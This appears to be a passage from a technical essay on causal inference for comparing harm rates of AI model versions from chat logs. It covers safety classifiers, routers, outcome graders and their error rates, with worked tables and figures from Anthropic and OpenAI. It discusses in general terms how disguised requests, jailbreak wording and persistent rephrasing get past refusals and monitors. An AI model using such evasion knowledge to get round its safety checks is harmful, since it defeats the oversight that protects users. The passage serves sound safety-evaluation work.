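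Classifiers that guard deployed models changed repeatedly in 2026. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July, it added a classifier to block a reported way around the model's safeguards. It acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Five weeks later, it retrained the biology classifier to recognise more benign uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The update reached Anthropic's own products on 6 August and was due to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms later, so customers using the same model could have different classifiers.

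The table's first row shows a cut of that size in false alarms. Specificity rises from 99% to 99.85% under the new version, and the adjusted ratio is 0.76. If the analyst instead runs the improved classifier on both versions' conversations, the ratio is 0.56. Updating the classifier therefore helps only when the analyst also rescores the old version's conversations.

Some classifiers differ between versions by design. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Anthropic matches safeguards to each model's capabilities. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, while Opus 5 keeps safeguards like those of the older Opus 4.8. The same toxicology question could trigger a flag under one version but not the other. Anthropic also considers account trust signals when refining these safeguards. If long-standing customers are both less likely to trigger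 a flag and quicker to adopt a new version, error rates will differ between versions even when the text and the classifier are identical.

Rescoring requires the original text, which developers may not keep. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would keep traffic on models of that class for 30 days and then delete it in almost all cases. A developer with such a policy has to rescore conversations before the text is deleted, or run the old and new classifiers side by side around each launch. Even a frozen classifier can lose sensitivity over time as users invent new ways to disguise requests, so it works best for comparing conversations from the same period.

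### When a classifier chooses the version

Routing also links the classifier to the version, but here the flag affects which version responds, so the arrow runs from W to A. Adjusting for the flag can then remove all the confounding, as in the antidepressant example from Nab and colleagues.

Suppose a router flags conversations with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, then sends a random 80% of flagged conversations and a random 20% of unflagged ones to the new version. As in the running example, there are two million conversations, 1.5% of them with ill intent, and the new version still halves the harm rate in both groups.

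| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share with ill intent, both versions (hidden) | 8.4% | 0.67% |
| Harmful replies, old version | 399 of 43,000 (0.93%) | 2,378 of 1,428,000 (0.17%) |
| Harmful replies, new version | 799 of 172,000 (0.46%) | 297 of 357,000 (0.08%) |
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The crude ratio is 1.10, because the new version received most of the flagged traffic. The adjusted ratio is exactly 0.50. Among flagged conversations, a random draw decides the version regardless of intent, so each version gets the same 8.4% share of ill-intended users. The two versions also get equal shares among unflagged conversations. This holds however accurate the flag is. Even if the classifier flagged people at random, the adjustment would work just as well, because routing on its output would amount to a randomised experiment.

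Adjustment here removes confounding by every cause, including ones the analyst hasn't thought of, but only if it uses the score that the router used at the time. Scores from a later, more accurate classifier won't work, because they didn't determine who got which version. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) therefore recommends recording how an algorithm assigns treatments, so that analysts can use the assignment probabilities directly instead of estimating them. For a chatbot, the developer would need to store the score, the threshold and the probability of each version with every routed message.

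The example also depends on the random element in the routing. Most safety routers presumably have none, and send every conversation above a threshold to the same model. No score then has conversations from both versions, so standardisation is impossible. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, average the algorithm's probability of recommending the treatment over a small neighbourhood around each set of inputs, then let the neighbourhood shrink. An effect can still be identified at inputs where the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. With a fixed threshold, this happens only at the threshold, where the analyst can compare conversations just above it with those just below.

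The threshold method has been applied to US pandemic relief, which the government allocated to hospitals by a formula. A simple regression suggested that each extra million dollars allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients, but an estimate based on the formula's cut-offs showed little or no effect. In harm comparisons, the method is limited because it estimates the effect only on borderline requests, while a developer may care most about the blatant ones, which all go to one version.

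### When users also choose

Adjusting for the score is no longer enough if users can override the router, because intent then affects A again and the flag is too weak to correct for the users' choices. In the routing example, suppose that 10% of the ill-intended users sent to the old version switch to the new one, and nobody else switches. The adjusted ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.58. If half of those ill-intended users switch, the ratio reaches 1.06, and the new version appears slightly more harmful than the old.

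The router's original decision was random within each score band, so an analyst can still compare conversations by the version the router selected, whichever version answered. When half of those ill-intended users switch, this comparison gives a ratio of 0.59. The ratio measures the effect of the router's decision, which is smaller than the effect of the model because some users switch away from the selected version.

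Narita and Yata use such a decision as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in treatment that affects the outcome only through the treatment. This recovers the effect among conversations where the router's decision determined the version, but leaves out people who would have insisted on the new version anyway, all of whom have ill intent in this example.

Real routers mix algorithmic and human decisions in this way. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its router for acute distress would override the user's choice of model (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system was switching models message by message when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to a user's technical review reported by The Decoder, harmless emotional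 or personal prompts also often went to a stricter model.

The sensitive messages that stayed with a user's chosen model were therefore mostly ones the router had missed. If those messages showed subtler signs of distress, that model's record on sensitive topics isn't comparable with that of the model that received the obvious cases. Switching models between messages complicates the comparison further, because each model may be continuing a conversation that another has shaped.

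When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers sent Claude Opus 4.8 requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to catch some harmless requests. To see how this affects a comparison, suppose the running example's classifier sends every flagged request for the new version to the old one.

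| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,025,800 | 974,200 |
| Harmful replies | 3,600 (351 per 100,000) | 685 (70 per 100,000) |

The new version has routed most of its difficult users to the old version, which raises the old version's harm rate. The crude ratio therefore drops from 0.75 to 0.20, and the new version appears to reduce harm by 80%. Because no flagged conversations remain with the new version, the two versions can be compared only on unflagged conversations, where the ratio is 0.59. The log contains no information on how the new version would have answered the flagged ones.

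According to Anthropic's help page on Fable, users can switch back to Fable after a fallback, edit a message and retry, or turn automatic switching off. If they do nothing, the weaker model answers the rest of the conversation, including any harmless messages. An analyst should therefore record both the model the user selected and the model that wrote each reply. Outsiders may struggle to do this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests at the time of the launch, reports that professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a lesser model. The help page now says that a label identifies the model behind each fallback response.

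### OpenAI's October 2025 production figures

A comparison from OpenAI combines several of these difficulties. On 3 October 2025, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the update with the version released on 15 August. OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% less common in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The estimated reduction was also 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

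OpenAI words the self-harm figure differently from the other two. It attributes the figure to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together, and refers to the responses of its models, in the plural. The changes in that period included sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Moving users away from a weaker model would lower the rate for the whole service even if no model had improved. The figure may be a sound measure of the total change in what users experienced, but it doesn't measure the effect of one version replacing another.

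Detection is difficult because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment. The company accepted some false positives to get useful recall (sensitivity), and a note in the report explains this trade-off with precision (positive predictive value).

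At a prevalence of 0.01%, a detector with the running example's 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right about fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages. Even a specificity of 99.99% would give a precision of only 44%. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates or state whether the same detector processed both versions' traffic. It warned that small differences in measurement could greatly affect the numbers, and that future results might not be comparable with past ones because its tools change.

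A change in the detector's precision could produce part of the reported improvement. Suppose the model responds badly in 20% of the conversations that the detector flags correctly and 2% of those it flags by mistake. If precision fell from 50% to 30% between the two periods, the measured rate of bad responses would drop from 11% to 7.4%, a reduction of about a third, with no change in the model. Assuming that mistakenly flagged conversations go badly no more often than correctly flagged ones, precision would have to fall by at least 65%, for example from 50% to 17.5%, to explain the whole 65% improvement.

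The routing also changed on the day of the update. According to OpenAI's release notes for 3 October, when the user had chosen automatic selection or a non-reasoning model, the router would now send conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model. The October version therefore received cases that had recently gone to a reasoning model. The comparison understates the improvement if those cases were harder than the ones the August version had handled, and overstates it if the router also sent many harmless emotional messages that the detector counted. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

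OpenAI reported two other kinds of evidence, automated tests and a review by clinicians. The tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and measured the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards. The table converts all three results to reductions in undesired responses.

| | Production traffic, compared with August GPT-5 | Automated tests, compared with August GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
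|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% (compliance rose from 27% to 92%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (77% to 91%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% (50% to 97%) | 42% |

The automated tests are the best evidence that the model itself improved, because the mix of users can't differ between versions when the test cases are fixed. They are weaker evidence of how much it improved in normal use. OpenAI built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), so cases where only the new version failed were unlikely to be included. OpenAI also cautions that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

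The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their results can't confirm a reduction relative to August's GPT-5. If the 65% reduction from August's GPT-5 and the 39% reduction from GPT-4o both applied to the same conversations, August's GPT-5 would have given about 1.7 times as many undesired responses about psychosis and mania as GPT-4o. That is possible, but the two comparisons used different conversations and judges, which could also explain the gap. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

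## Classifier error that depends on the harmful output

A classifier can err equally often on both versions' users and still fail the other half of the nondifferential condition, which requires its errors to be independent of the output. In medical studies, separate processes often produce the confounder's record and the outcome. In the antidepressant example from Nab and colleagues, a gap in the prescription record has no obvious bearing on whether a patient breaks a hip, once we know which sedatives the patient really takes. With a chatbot, wording that causes the classifier to misjudge a user's intent may also cause the model to produce harmful output.

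### The request-text graph

The text of the request (T) now comes between intent (U) and both the flag (W) and the output (Y), with an arrow from U to T and arrows from T to W and Y. The arrows from U to the version (A) and from A to Y are unchanged.

Among ill-intended requests to the old version, intent and version are fixed, but the wording still varies from blunt to careful. Wording (T) affects both the chance of a flag and the chance of a harmful reply, so the flag and the output remain related. The flag (W) is still independent of the version (A) given intent (U), because the only open path between them runs through intent.

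*Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* (Hernán and Cole, 2009) gives a medical example of error that depends on the outcome. If researchers ask people with dementia which drugs they used to take, the disease distorts their answers. A reply can't distort a flag computed before it, but the statistical problem is the same. *Results on differential and dependent measurement error* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2012) calls the error differential in both cases.

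Keith and colleagues distinguish text that stands in for an unrecorded confounder from text that is itself the confounder, as when the content of a social media post affects both whether a censor removes it and how much its author posts later. A chatbot request has both roles, since it is evidence of the user's intent and also directly causes the reply.

Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, studied classifiers that stand in for an unmeasured variable. In their main example, a classifier infers from hospital discharge notes whether a patient smokes, so that researchers can estimate the effect of smoking on lung cancer. The patient's age, smoking and cancer all precede the notes and can affect their wording. Wood-Doughty and colleagues therefore let the classifier's error rates depend on the outcome, cancer, and correct for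 the errors using rates measured separately for each combination of cancer and the confounder, age.

The correction was unstable in their experiments, which used simulated data and Yelp reviews. It divides by probabilities that can be very small, and the researchers estimated these from a fairly small labelled set, so the corrected estimates varied enormously. On the simulated data, where the classifier was almost perfect, ignoring its errors worked better than correcting for them. The researchers also left open what to do when text changes the outcome, as it normally does with a chatbot and as it does when a doctor's notes alter a patient's later care.

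### When the model refuses what the classifier catches

In an extreme form of the running example, half of the ill-intended requests are explicit and half are disguised. The classifier always flags the explicit requests, and both model versions always refuse them. The classifier never flags the disguised requests. For the average harm rates among ill-intended users to stay at 10% and 5%, the disguised requests must draw harmful replies 20% of the time under the old version and 10% under the new.

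| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit ill-intended requests, all flagged (hidden) | 5,000 (0% harmful) | 10,000 (0% harmful) |
| Disguised ill-intended requests, none flagged (hidden) | 5,000 (20% harmful) | 10,000 (10% harmful) |
| Other requests, 1% flagged (hidden) | 990,000 (0.1% harmful) | 980,000 (0.05% harmful) |
| Harmful replies when flagged | 10 of 14,900 (0.07%) | 5 of 19,800 (0.02%) |
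| Harmful replies when unflagged | 1,980 of 985,100 (0.20%) | 1,485 of 980,200 (0.15%) |

The crude risk ratio is 0.749 and the true one is 0.50, as before. Adjusting for the flag gives 0.752, slightly further from the true value. This happens because the flagged conversations are now the safest ones, and the new version has more of them. Standardisation reduces the new version's share of flagged conversations, which raises its harm rate from 149.0 to 149.3 per 100,000. It increases the old version's share, which lowers its rate from 199.0 to 198.7.

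The classifier has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99% under both versions, so its error is independent of the version. However, the error depends strongly on whether the reply was harmful. Of the ill-intended requests sent to the old version, the classifier flags none of the 1,000 that got a harmful reply and 56% of the 9,000 that got a harmless one.

The monotonicity check passes because flagged conversations have the lower harm rate under both versions. An analyst who applied the partial control result would see the estimate rise from 0.749 to 0.752 and conclude that the new version reduces harm by at most 25%, when the real reduction is 50%. The one remaining clue to the error is that, if the classifier flags ill intent more often than other intent, the theorem's assumptions would imply that ill intent makes harmful replies less likely, which is hard to believe.

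The clue is absent in milder cases. In the next table, sensitivity is always 50%, specificity is always 99%, and the new version's harm rates are always half the old version's. The cases differ only in which ill-intended requests the classifier catches.

| Old version's harm rate for ill-intended requests, flagged | Same, unflagged | Adjusted risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.75 |
| 2% | 18% | 0.74 |
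| 10% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.63 |

In the second row, flagged conversations draw more harmful replies than unflagged ones under both versions, as expected. The adjusted ratio is a valid upper bound on the true ratio, but 97% of the confounding remains. The last row shows the reverse case, in which the classifier flags exactly the requests that succeed. This classifier adjusts for confounding about as well as one with 80% sensitivity and nondifferential error. Sensitivity and specificity therefore don't determine how well a flag adjusts for confounding.

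The first two rows are probably closer to current chatbots than the last, because classifiers and models both recognise blunt requests easily. As refusals improve, more of the remaining harm comes from requests that don't look harmful, which a classifier is most likely to miss. The last row could apply to a well-known jailbreak (a standard wording that gets past refusals) if the classifier has learned to recognise it and the models have not learned to refuse it.

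The monotonicity check can also fail when ill intent raises harm under both versions. Suppose the old version gives harmful replies to 10% of both explicit and disguised requests, and the new version differs only in refusing every explicit one. The new version's average harm rate is still 5% for ill-intended users, against 0.05% for everyone else. But flagged conversations have a higher harm rate than unflagged ones under the old version (3.4% against 0.15%) and a lower rate under the new version (0.02% against 0.15%). An analyst would read this as a reversal in the effect of intent.

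### Adjusting for the text itself

The same graph also offers a solution. In a single exchange with a model that has no memory of the user, intent can reach the reply only through the text. The backdoor path runs from A back to U, on to T and then to Y, so adjusting for T blocks it. The rate for version a is

E[Yₐ] = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = a, T = t) × P(T = t), summed over all texts t

and intent doesn't appear in the formula. A locksmith and a burglar who type the same question face the same chances of a harmful reply. Among people who sent that question, it doesn't matter if one version had more burglars. Adjusting for the text still works if a router also used the text to choose the version.

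In the extreme case, standardising by the three kinds of wording (explicit, disguised and ordinary) gives exactly 0.50. When this graph holds, all residual confounding comes from information in the text that the flag or score discards. An analyst then needs to know whether requests with the same score still differ in ways related to both the version and the harm.

Few long requests are ever repeated word for word, so an analyst has to compare requests through some summary of the text. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, describe two kinds of summary that keep enough information. A balancing score, an idea due to Rosenbaum and Rubin, is any summary b(T) for which the full text provides no further information about the version:

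P(A = 1 | T) = P(A = 1 | b(T))

The simplest one is the propensity score, which is P(A = 1 | T) itself. In the running example, the new version handles 66.7% of ill-intended conversations and 49.7% of the others. If p is the probability of ill intent given the full text, then

P(A = 1 | T) = 66.7% × p + 49.7% × (1 − p)

The text predicts the version only through p, so p is a balancing score. An ideal intent score would therefore remove all the confounding, even though it could not distinguish the locksmith from the burglar. The four-band score in the earlier example left 39% of the confounding. On the request-text graph, this could happen only if the text contained evidence of intent that the score did not capture.

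The other kind of summary is a prognostic score, which keeps everything in the text that predicts the outcome. For two model versions, it would consist of the probability of a harmful reply under each. In the extreme case, the old version's probabilities are 0% for explicit requests, 20% for disguised ones and 0.1% for ordinary ones, so a prognostic score would separate out the disguised requests that the flag misses. A score trained to predict harmful replies might therefore adjust better than one trained to detect bad intentions. But the old version's million conversations include only 1,990 harmful replies to train it on.

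The method of adjustment also matters. *Reading Between the Lines* (Dawoud and El-Shamy, 2026) tested adjustment for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, on a synthetic benchmark with a known effect. The embeddings contained confounding information that the structured data lacked, but estimators based on decision trees still left a bias of 24%. A neural network reduced the bias to less than 1% in magnitude. One synthetic benchmark is weak evidence that neural networks are always better, but it shows that an analyst can have the necessary information and still fail to remove the bias.

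### Overlap between the versions' requests

Adjusting for text requires overlap, meaning that every kind of request must have some chance of going to either version. D'Amour and colleagues point out that adjusting for more variables makes it less likely that a confounder has been left out, but also makes it easier to predict which version each user got, so overlap is less likely to hold. Keith and colleagues list the consequences for text as an open problem.

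If text predicts the version only through intent, overlap in intent guarantees overlap in text. In the running example, the new version's share stays between 49.7% and 66.7% for any request. In real logs, overlap can fail because text also predicts the version in other ways. A message about last week's news can't have gone to a version that the developer retired last month, and a message may mention a feature that only the new version has. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that in such cases it is hard even to make sense of the counterfactual outcome.

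D'Amour and colleagues derive a limit on how much of the data remains usable:

share of requests with a chance between m and 1 − m of going to the new version ≤ (1 − accuracy) / m

If the best possible classifier can guess the version from the text with 98% accuracy, at most 20% of requests have between a 10% and a 90% chance of going to the new version. The analyst can discard requests outside that range, but the result then applies only to the requests that remain.

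One check is to train a classifier to guess the model version from users' opening messages. In the running example, someone who knew each user's intent could guess the version correctly only 50.5% of the time. If the classifier does much better than that on fresh data, something other than intent links the text to the version. It might be harmless, such as a date, or it might be another confounder, such as a language in which both versions are less safe.

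Ideally, an adjustment would use the confounding information in the text and ignore whatever predicts only the treatment (here, the model version). Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, train a representation of text to do this. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, instead delete or mask the words that reveal the treatment before building the representation. They prove that deletion preserves overlap if, given the true confounders, the remaining text carries no further information about the treatment. They also warn against erasing everything that predicts the treatment, because confounders predict it too.

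Both papers study treatments that are part of the text, such as the politeness of a complaint or the sentiment of a review, so overlap is a harder problem there than in comparisons of model versions. But an analyst comparing versions could easily use masking too, by removing dates, version names and mentions of new features from requests before scoring them, provided those words don't affect how harmful the replies are.

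Estimating the effect among only one version's users requires less overlap. For the new version's users, the old version must have received every kind of request they send, but it may also have received requests that the new version never did. Keith and colleagues caution against adjusting for all the available text without human validation, because nobody could then diagnose the errors. Replaying the logged requests to both versions holds the text itself fixed, so the analyst doesn't need a summary of it.

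### When the text is not enough

The argument for adjusting by text assumes that intent affects the outcome only through the text. The first exception is a harm policy that refers to the user's purpose. For example, a policy might count an explanation of how a poison works as harmful when the reader plans to use it, but not when the reader is a pharmacology student. Intent then affects whether the same reply to the same request is harmful, so the graph needs a direct arrow from U to Y. Jin and Syrgkanis include such an arrow because a user's hidden state can affect how someone judges the output even when it can't affect the output itself. An outcome grader that reads only the request and the reply can't observe purpose either, so adjusting for the text would recover the effect on what the grader labels harmful, not on harm as the policy defines it.

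Multi-turn conversations are another exception. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their assumption about hidden user states to single-round generation, and say that it fails when users interact with the model repeatedly. Two users may send the same first message, but after a refusal the determined one keeps rephrasing while the curious one gives up. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting a harmful reply, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of getting at least one.

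Suppose the two versions are identical and receive the same opening message, but determined users send 20% of the copies that reach the old version and 40% of those that reach the new one. Harmful replies would then appear in 12% of the old version's conversations and 19% of the new version's, a ratio of 1.58, even though the analyst has matched the opening text exactly. Adjusting for the later messages doesn't solve this, because any extra attempts that a version's refusals provoke are part of that version's effect. Studying only first replies avoids the problem but leaves out any harm that persistence produces.

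Stored memory can also change the output for the same request. For example, a model may answer a question differently for a user who described a grudge against a neighbour in an earlier conversation. Custom instructions and uploaded files can have the same effect. Treating everything the model received as part of T solves this, but requires the developer to log it. Memory is further complicated because it may result from the user's earlier conversations with one of the versions being compared.

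### Errors in the outcome grader

So far we have assumed that the log records harmful output correctly. In practice, an outcome grader usually supplies the label, and its false positives matter a lot because harm is rare. In the running example, the true standardised rates are 248 per 100,000 for the old version and 124 per 100,000 for the new one. The next table assumes perfect adjustment for intent and a grader that detects 90% of harmful replies from either version.

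| False positive rate, old version | False positive rate, new version | Measured risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.59 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.85 |
| 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.77 |
| 0.05% | 0.20% | 1.14 |

The missed cases have no effect in the first row because the grader misses the same proportion under both versions, and that proportion cancels in the ratio. An equal false positive rate, however, adds nearly the same amount to both measured rates, which moves their ratio closer to 1. Even at a false positive rate of 0.5%, more than two-thirds of the old version's positive labels are wrong, and a halving of harm looks like a 15% reduction.

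Even a false positive rate of 0.05% would be too high to fit OpenAI's figures for hateful output, which were 17.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. If those figures are simple counts of a grader's positive labels, its false positive rate for GPT-5.2 can't have been much above 0.018%, because false positives alone would otherwise exceed the total. Smaller error rates could still distort the comparison. If 10 per 100,000 were false positives in each period and the grader missed nothing, the real rates would be 7.8 and 29.0, an increase by a factor of 3.7 instead of 2.2.

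Equal false positive rates move the adjusted ratio towards 1. In the running example, giving the flag a false positive rate of 0.05% raises the adjusted ratio from 0.63 to 0.71, which is still a valid upper bound on the true ratio of 0.50. But an upper bound above 1 would fall, and might then be below the true ratio.

In the last two rows, the grader's error is differential, meaning that it depends on the version. Hernán and Cole give the example of a doctor who suspects that statins damage the liver and therefore monitors patients on statins more closely. A grader might raise more false alarms on a new version that explains its refusals, because the explanations repeat dangerous words from the request. Jin and Syrgkanis cite research showing that automatic evaluators are biased by answer length and favour text they generated themselves, so a grader built on one of the two versions is especially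 suspect. In the last row, a version that halves harm appears to increase it by 14%, and no improvement to the intent flag would reveal the mistake.

VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, show how large such a difference would have to be to explain a result. Let s₁/s₀ be the ratio of the grader's sensitivity under the new version to its sensitivity under the old, and f₁/f₀ the same ratio for false positives. If the new version is truly no more harmful than the old, then

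true risk ratio ≤ measured risk ratio / min(s₁/s₀, f₁/f₀)

In the fourth row these ratios are 1 and 2, so the true ratio is at most 0.77. The grader could account for all of the measured ratio of 0.77 only if its sensitivity or its false positive rate under the new version were no more than 77% of the old version's. A developer can test this by having people label a sample of replies from each version. VanderWeele and Li note that researchers often dismiss measurement error because they assume it only weakens an association, which is not a safe assumption when the error is differential.

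### Errors shared by the flag and the grader

VanderWeele and Hernán call errors in two measurements dependent when the measurements remain related after we fix the true values of both variables. Hernán and Cole give the example of a telephone interview in which a person with a poor memory gives wrong answers about both past drug use and past illnesses. VanderWeele and Hernán's paper concerns errors in the exposure and the outcome, but in chat logs the developer knows the exposure, which is the model version. The errors that could be dependent are therefore those in the intent flag and the grader's label.

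Violent fiction in chat logs could cause both classifiers to make errors on the same conversation. The intent classifier may flag a novelist's request for a murder scene, and the grader may flag the resulting scene, although the novelist means no harm and the policy allows the scene. These errors can bias the comparison even if both classifiers treat the two model versions identically.

Suppose the versions are identical, so the true ratio is 1.00. Each gives harmful replies to 1% of ill-intended requests and 0.01% of others. The numbers of users and the flag's error rates match the running example, and all the flag's false alarms are violent fiction. The grader detects every harmful reply but also marks as harmful 10% of the harmless replies to violent fiction. The table compares this grader with a perfect one and with one that makes the same number of mistakes, spread evenly over all harmless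 replies to well-meaning users.

| Grader | Crude risk ratio | Adjusted risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| Mistakes spread evenly | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| All mistakes on violent fiction | 1.07 | 0.77 |

The two versions are identical, but the shared errors make the new one appear to reduce harm by 23%. Fiction makes up 55% of the old version's flagged conversations and 38% of the new version's, because more of the new version's flagged users have ill intent. The grader marks about 10% of replies to fiction as harmful, compared with 1% of replies to ill-intended users, so the old version's flagged group looks worse. In this case, adjusting for the flag gives a less accurate estimate than the crude comparison.

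The partial control result would add to the error, because an analyst who saw the ratio fall from 1.07 to 0.77 would conclude that the true ratio was 0.77 or less. The monotonicity check would not reveal the problem, because the grader marks more replies as harmful in flagged conversations under both versions.

An analyst who suspects a shared cause can adjust for it directly. If a separate label identified all the violent fiction, standardising by that label and the flag together would give a ratio of 1.02. Alternatively, people can check every reply that the grader marks as harmful. These two million conversations contain about 2,470 such replies, of which roughly 1,970 are false positives. Removing the false positives would restore the first row of the table, where the adjusted estimate of 1.27 is still wrong but lies between the crude estimate and the truth.

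## Correcting the estimate with measured error rates

A developer that knows how often the intent flag is wrong can correct the errors arithmetically and recover the true effect. Standardising by intent requires only counts, and an analyst with the right error rates can work out how many conversations of each kind had ill intent, even though nobody can tell which flagged conversations really did. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, remarks that this is far from obvious, since one might expect uncertainty about individual conversations to leave a range of possible effects at best.

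### The matrix correction

The analyst first sorts the conversations into four cells, one for each combination of version and outcome. The flagged conversations in a cell are the ill-intended ones that the classifier caught, plus its false alarms:

share flagged = sensitivity × share with ill intent + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share with ill intent)

Solving for the share with ill intent gives

share with ill intent = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

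where the false positive rate is 1 − specificity. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. Intent with more than two levels needs one such equation per label, and the analyst solves them together by inverting a matrix, hence the name.

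The next table applies the formula to the running example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Old version, harmful | Old version, harmless | New version, harmful | New version, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,990 | 998,010 | 1,490 | 998,510 |
| Flagged | 810 | 17,090 | 805 | 24,995 |
| Share flagged | 40.7% | 1.71% | 54.0% | 2.50% |
| Corrected share with ill intent | 50.3% | 0.90% | 67.1% | 1.90% |
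| Corrected number with ill intent | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |

The last row matches the hidden counts, so standardising by it gives the true risk ratio of 0.50.

### A half-point error in specificity

The corrected ratio is exact only because the assumed error rates are exact. If the analyst assumes a specificity of 98.5% when it is really 99%, the corrected ratio is 0.34, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.63.

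| Assumed specificity | Estimated ill-intended conversations (old, new) | Estimated harm rate among them (old, new) | Corrected risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | 1,100, 11,200 | 86%, 8.9% | 0.17 |
| 98.5% | 3,700, 13,800 | 27%, 7.2% | 0.34 |
| **99%** | **10,000, 20,000** | **10%, 5%** | **0.50** |
| 99.5% | 16,200, 26,200 | 6.2%, 3.8% | 0.57 |
| 100% | 22,400, 32,300 | 4.5%, 3.1% | 0.61 |

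Most of the error arises in the old version's harmless cell, which has 17,090 flags. At a specificity of 99%, the analyst subtracts about 9,980 of them as false alarms and keeps 7,110. At 98.5%, the analyst subtracts 14,970 and keeps 2,120, so the estimated number of ill-intended conversations in that cell falls from 9,000 to 2,700. The harmful cell barely changes because it is so small that the extra half point removes only ten flags. The analyst therefore divides almost the same number of harmful replies by far fewer ill-intended conversations, which makes the old version look much more dangerous when users have ill intent. The new version has twice as many ill-intended conversations, so the mistake distorts its rate less.

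This happens because ill intent is rare. Half a percentage point of a million conversations is 5,000, which is half the number of ill-intended conversations with the old version. If 10% of the old version's users and 20% of the new version's had ill intent, the same mistake would change the corrected ratio only from 0.50 to 0.48.

Overstating specificity is safer than understating it. With both of the too-high values in the table, the corrected ratio falls between the true ratio and the uncorrected one. Mistakes about sensitivity matter less than mistakes about specificity, because the assumed sensitivity cancels out of the estimated harm rate among ill-intended users. Assuming a sensitivity of 70% gives a ratio of 0.47, and assuming 90% gives 0.52.

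### Error rates that the logs rule out

Some assumed error rates produce impossible results, so the analyst can discard them without labelling anything. A cell's share of ill intent can't be negative, so the false positive rate can't exceed the lowest flagged share, 1.71%, and specificity must be at least 98.3%. The share can't exceed 1 either, so sensitivity must be at least the highest flagged share, 54%. Both limits assume nondifferential error and a classifier that flags ill intent more often than other intent.

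These limits are too wide to settle the comparison. With sensitivity at 80%, the corrected ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.61 across the specificities that remain possible. If sensitivity also varies across its possible values, the range is 0.09 to 0.63. The upper limit is the ordinary adjusted estimate, which corresponds to a classifier that makes no mistakes.

In smaller logs, chance also affects the limits. The minimum sensitivity comes from the new version's 1,490 harmful conversations, and a log with only 15 would give a very rough figure.

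### Labelling a sample by hand

A developer can measure the error rates by asking people to judge the user's intent in a sample of conversations. These reviewers should read only what the user wrote before the reply, without knowing which version answered or whether the classifier flagged the conversation. Otherwise, a shocking reply might lead them to think the user meant harm.

A simple random sample is inefficient. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of a corrected share, which for intent is

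[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + s² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here p is the share flagged among n logged conversations, s is the corrected share with ill intent, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled conversations with and without ill intent. When s is 1%, the specificity term has a weight of 0.98 and the sensitivity term has a weight of 0.0001. With 1,000 labels of each kind, the specificity term contributes about 600 times as much variance as the sensitivity term, and the 95% interval for the old version's 1% share is about 0.2% to 1.8%.

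Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the human labels alone. Their condition isn't met when ill intent is rare. With randomly chosen conversations, correcting the old version's flagged share gives nearly twice the variance of using only the share that people labelled as ill-intended.

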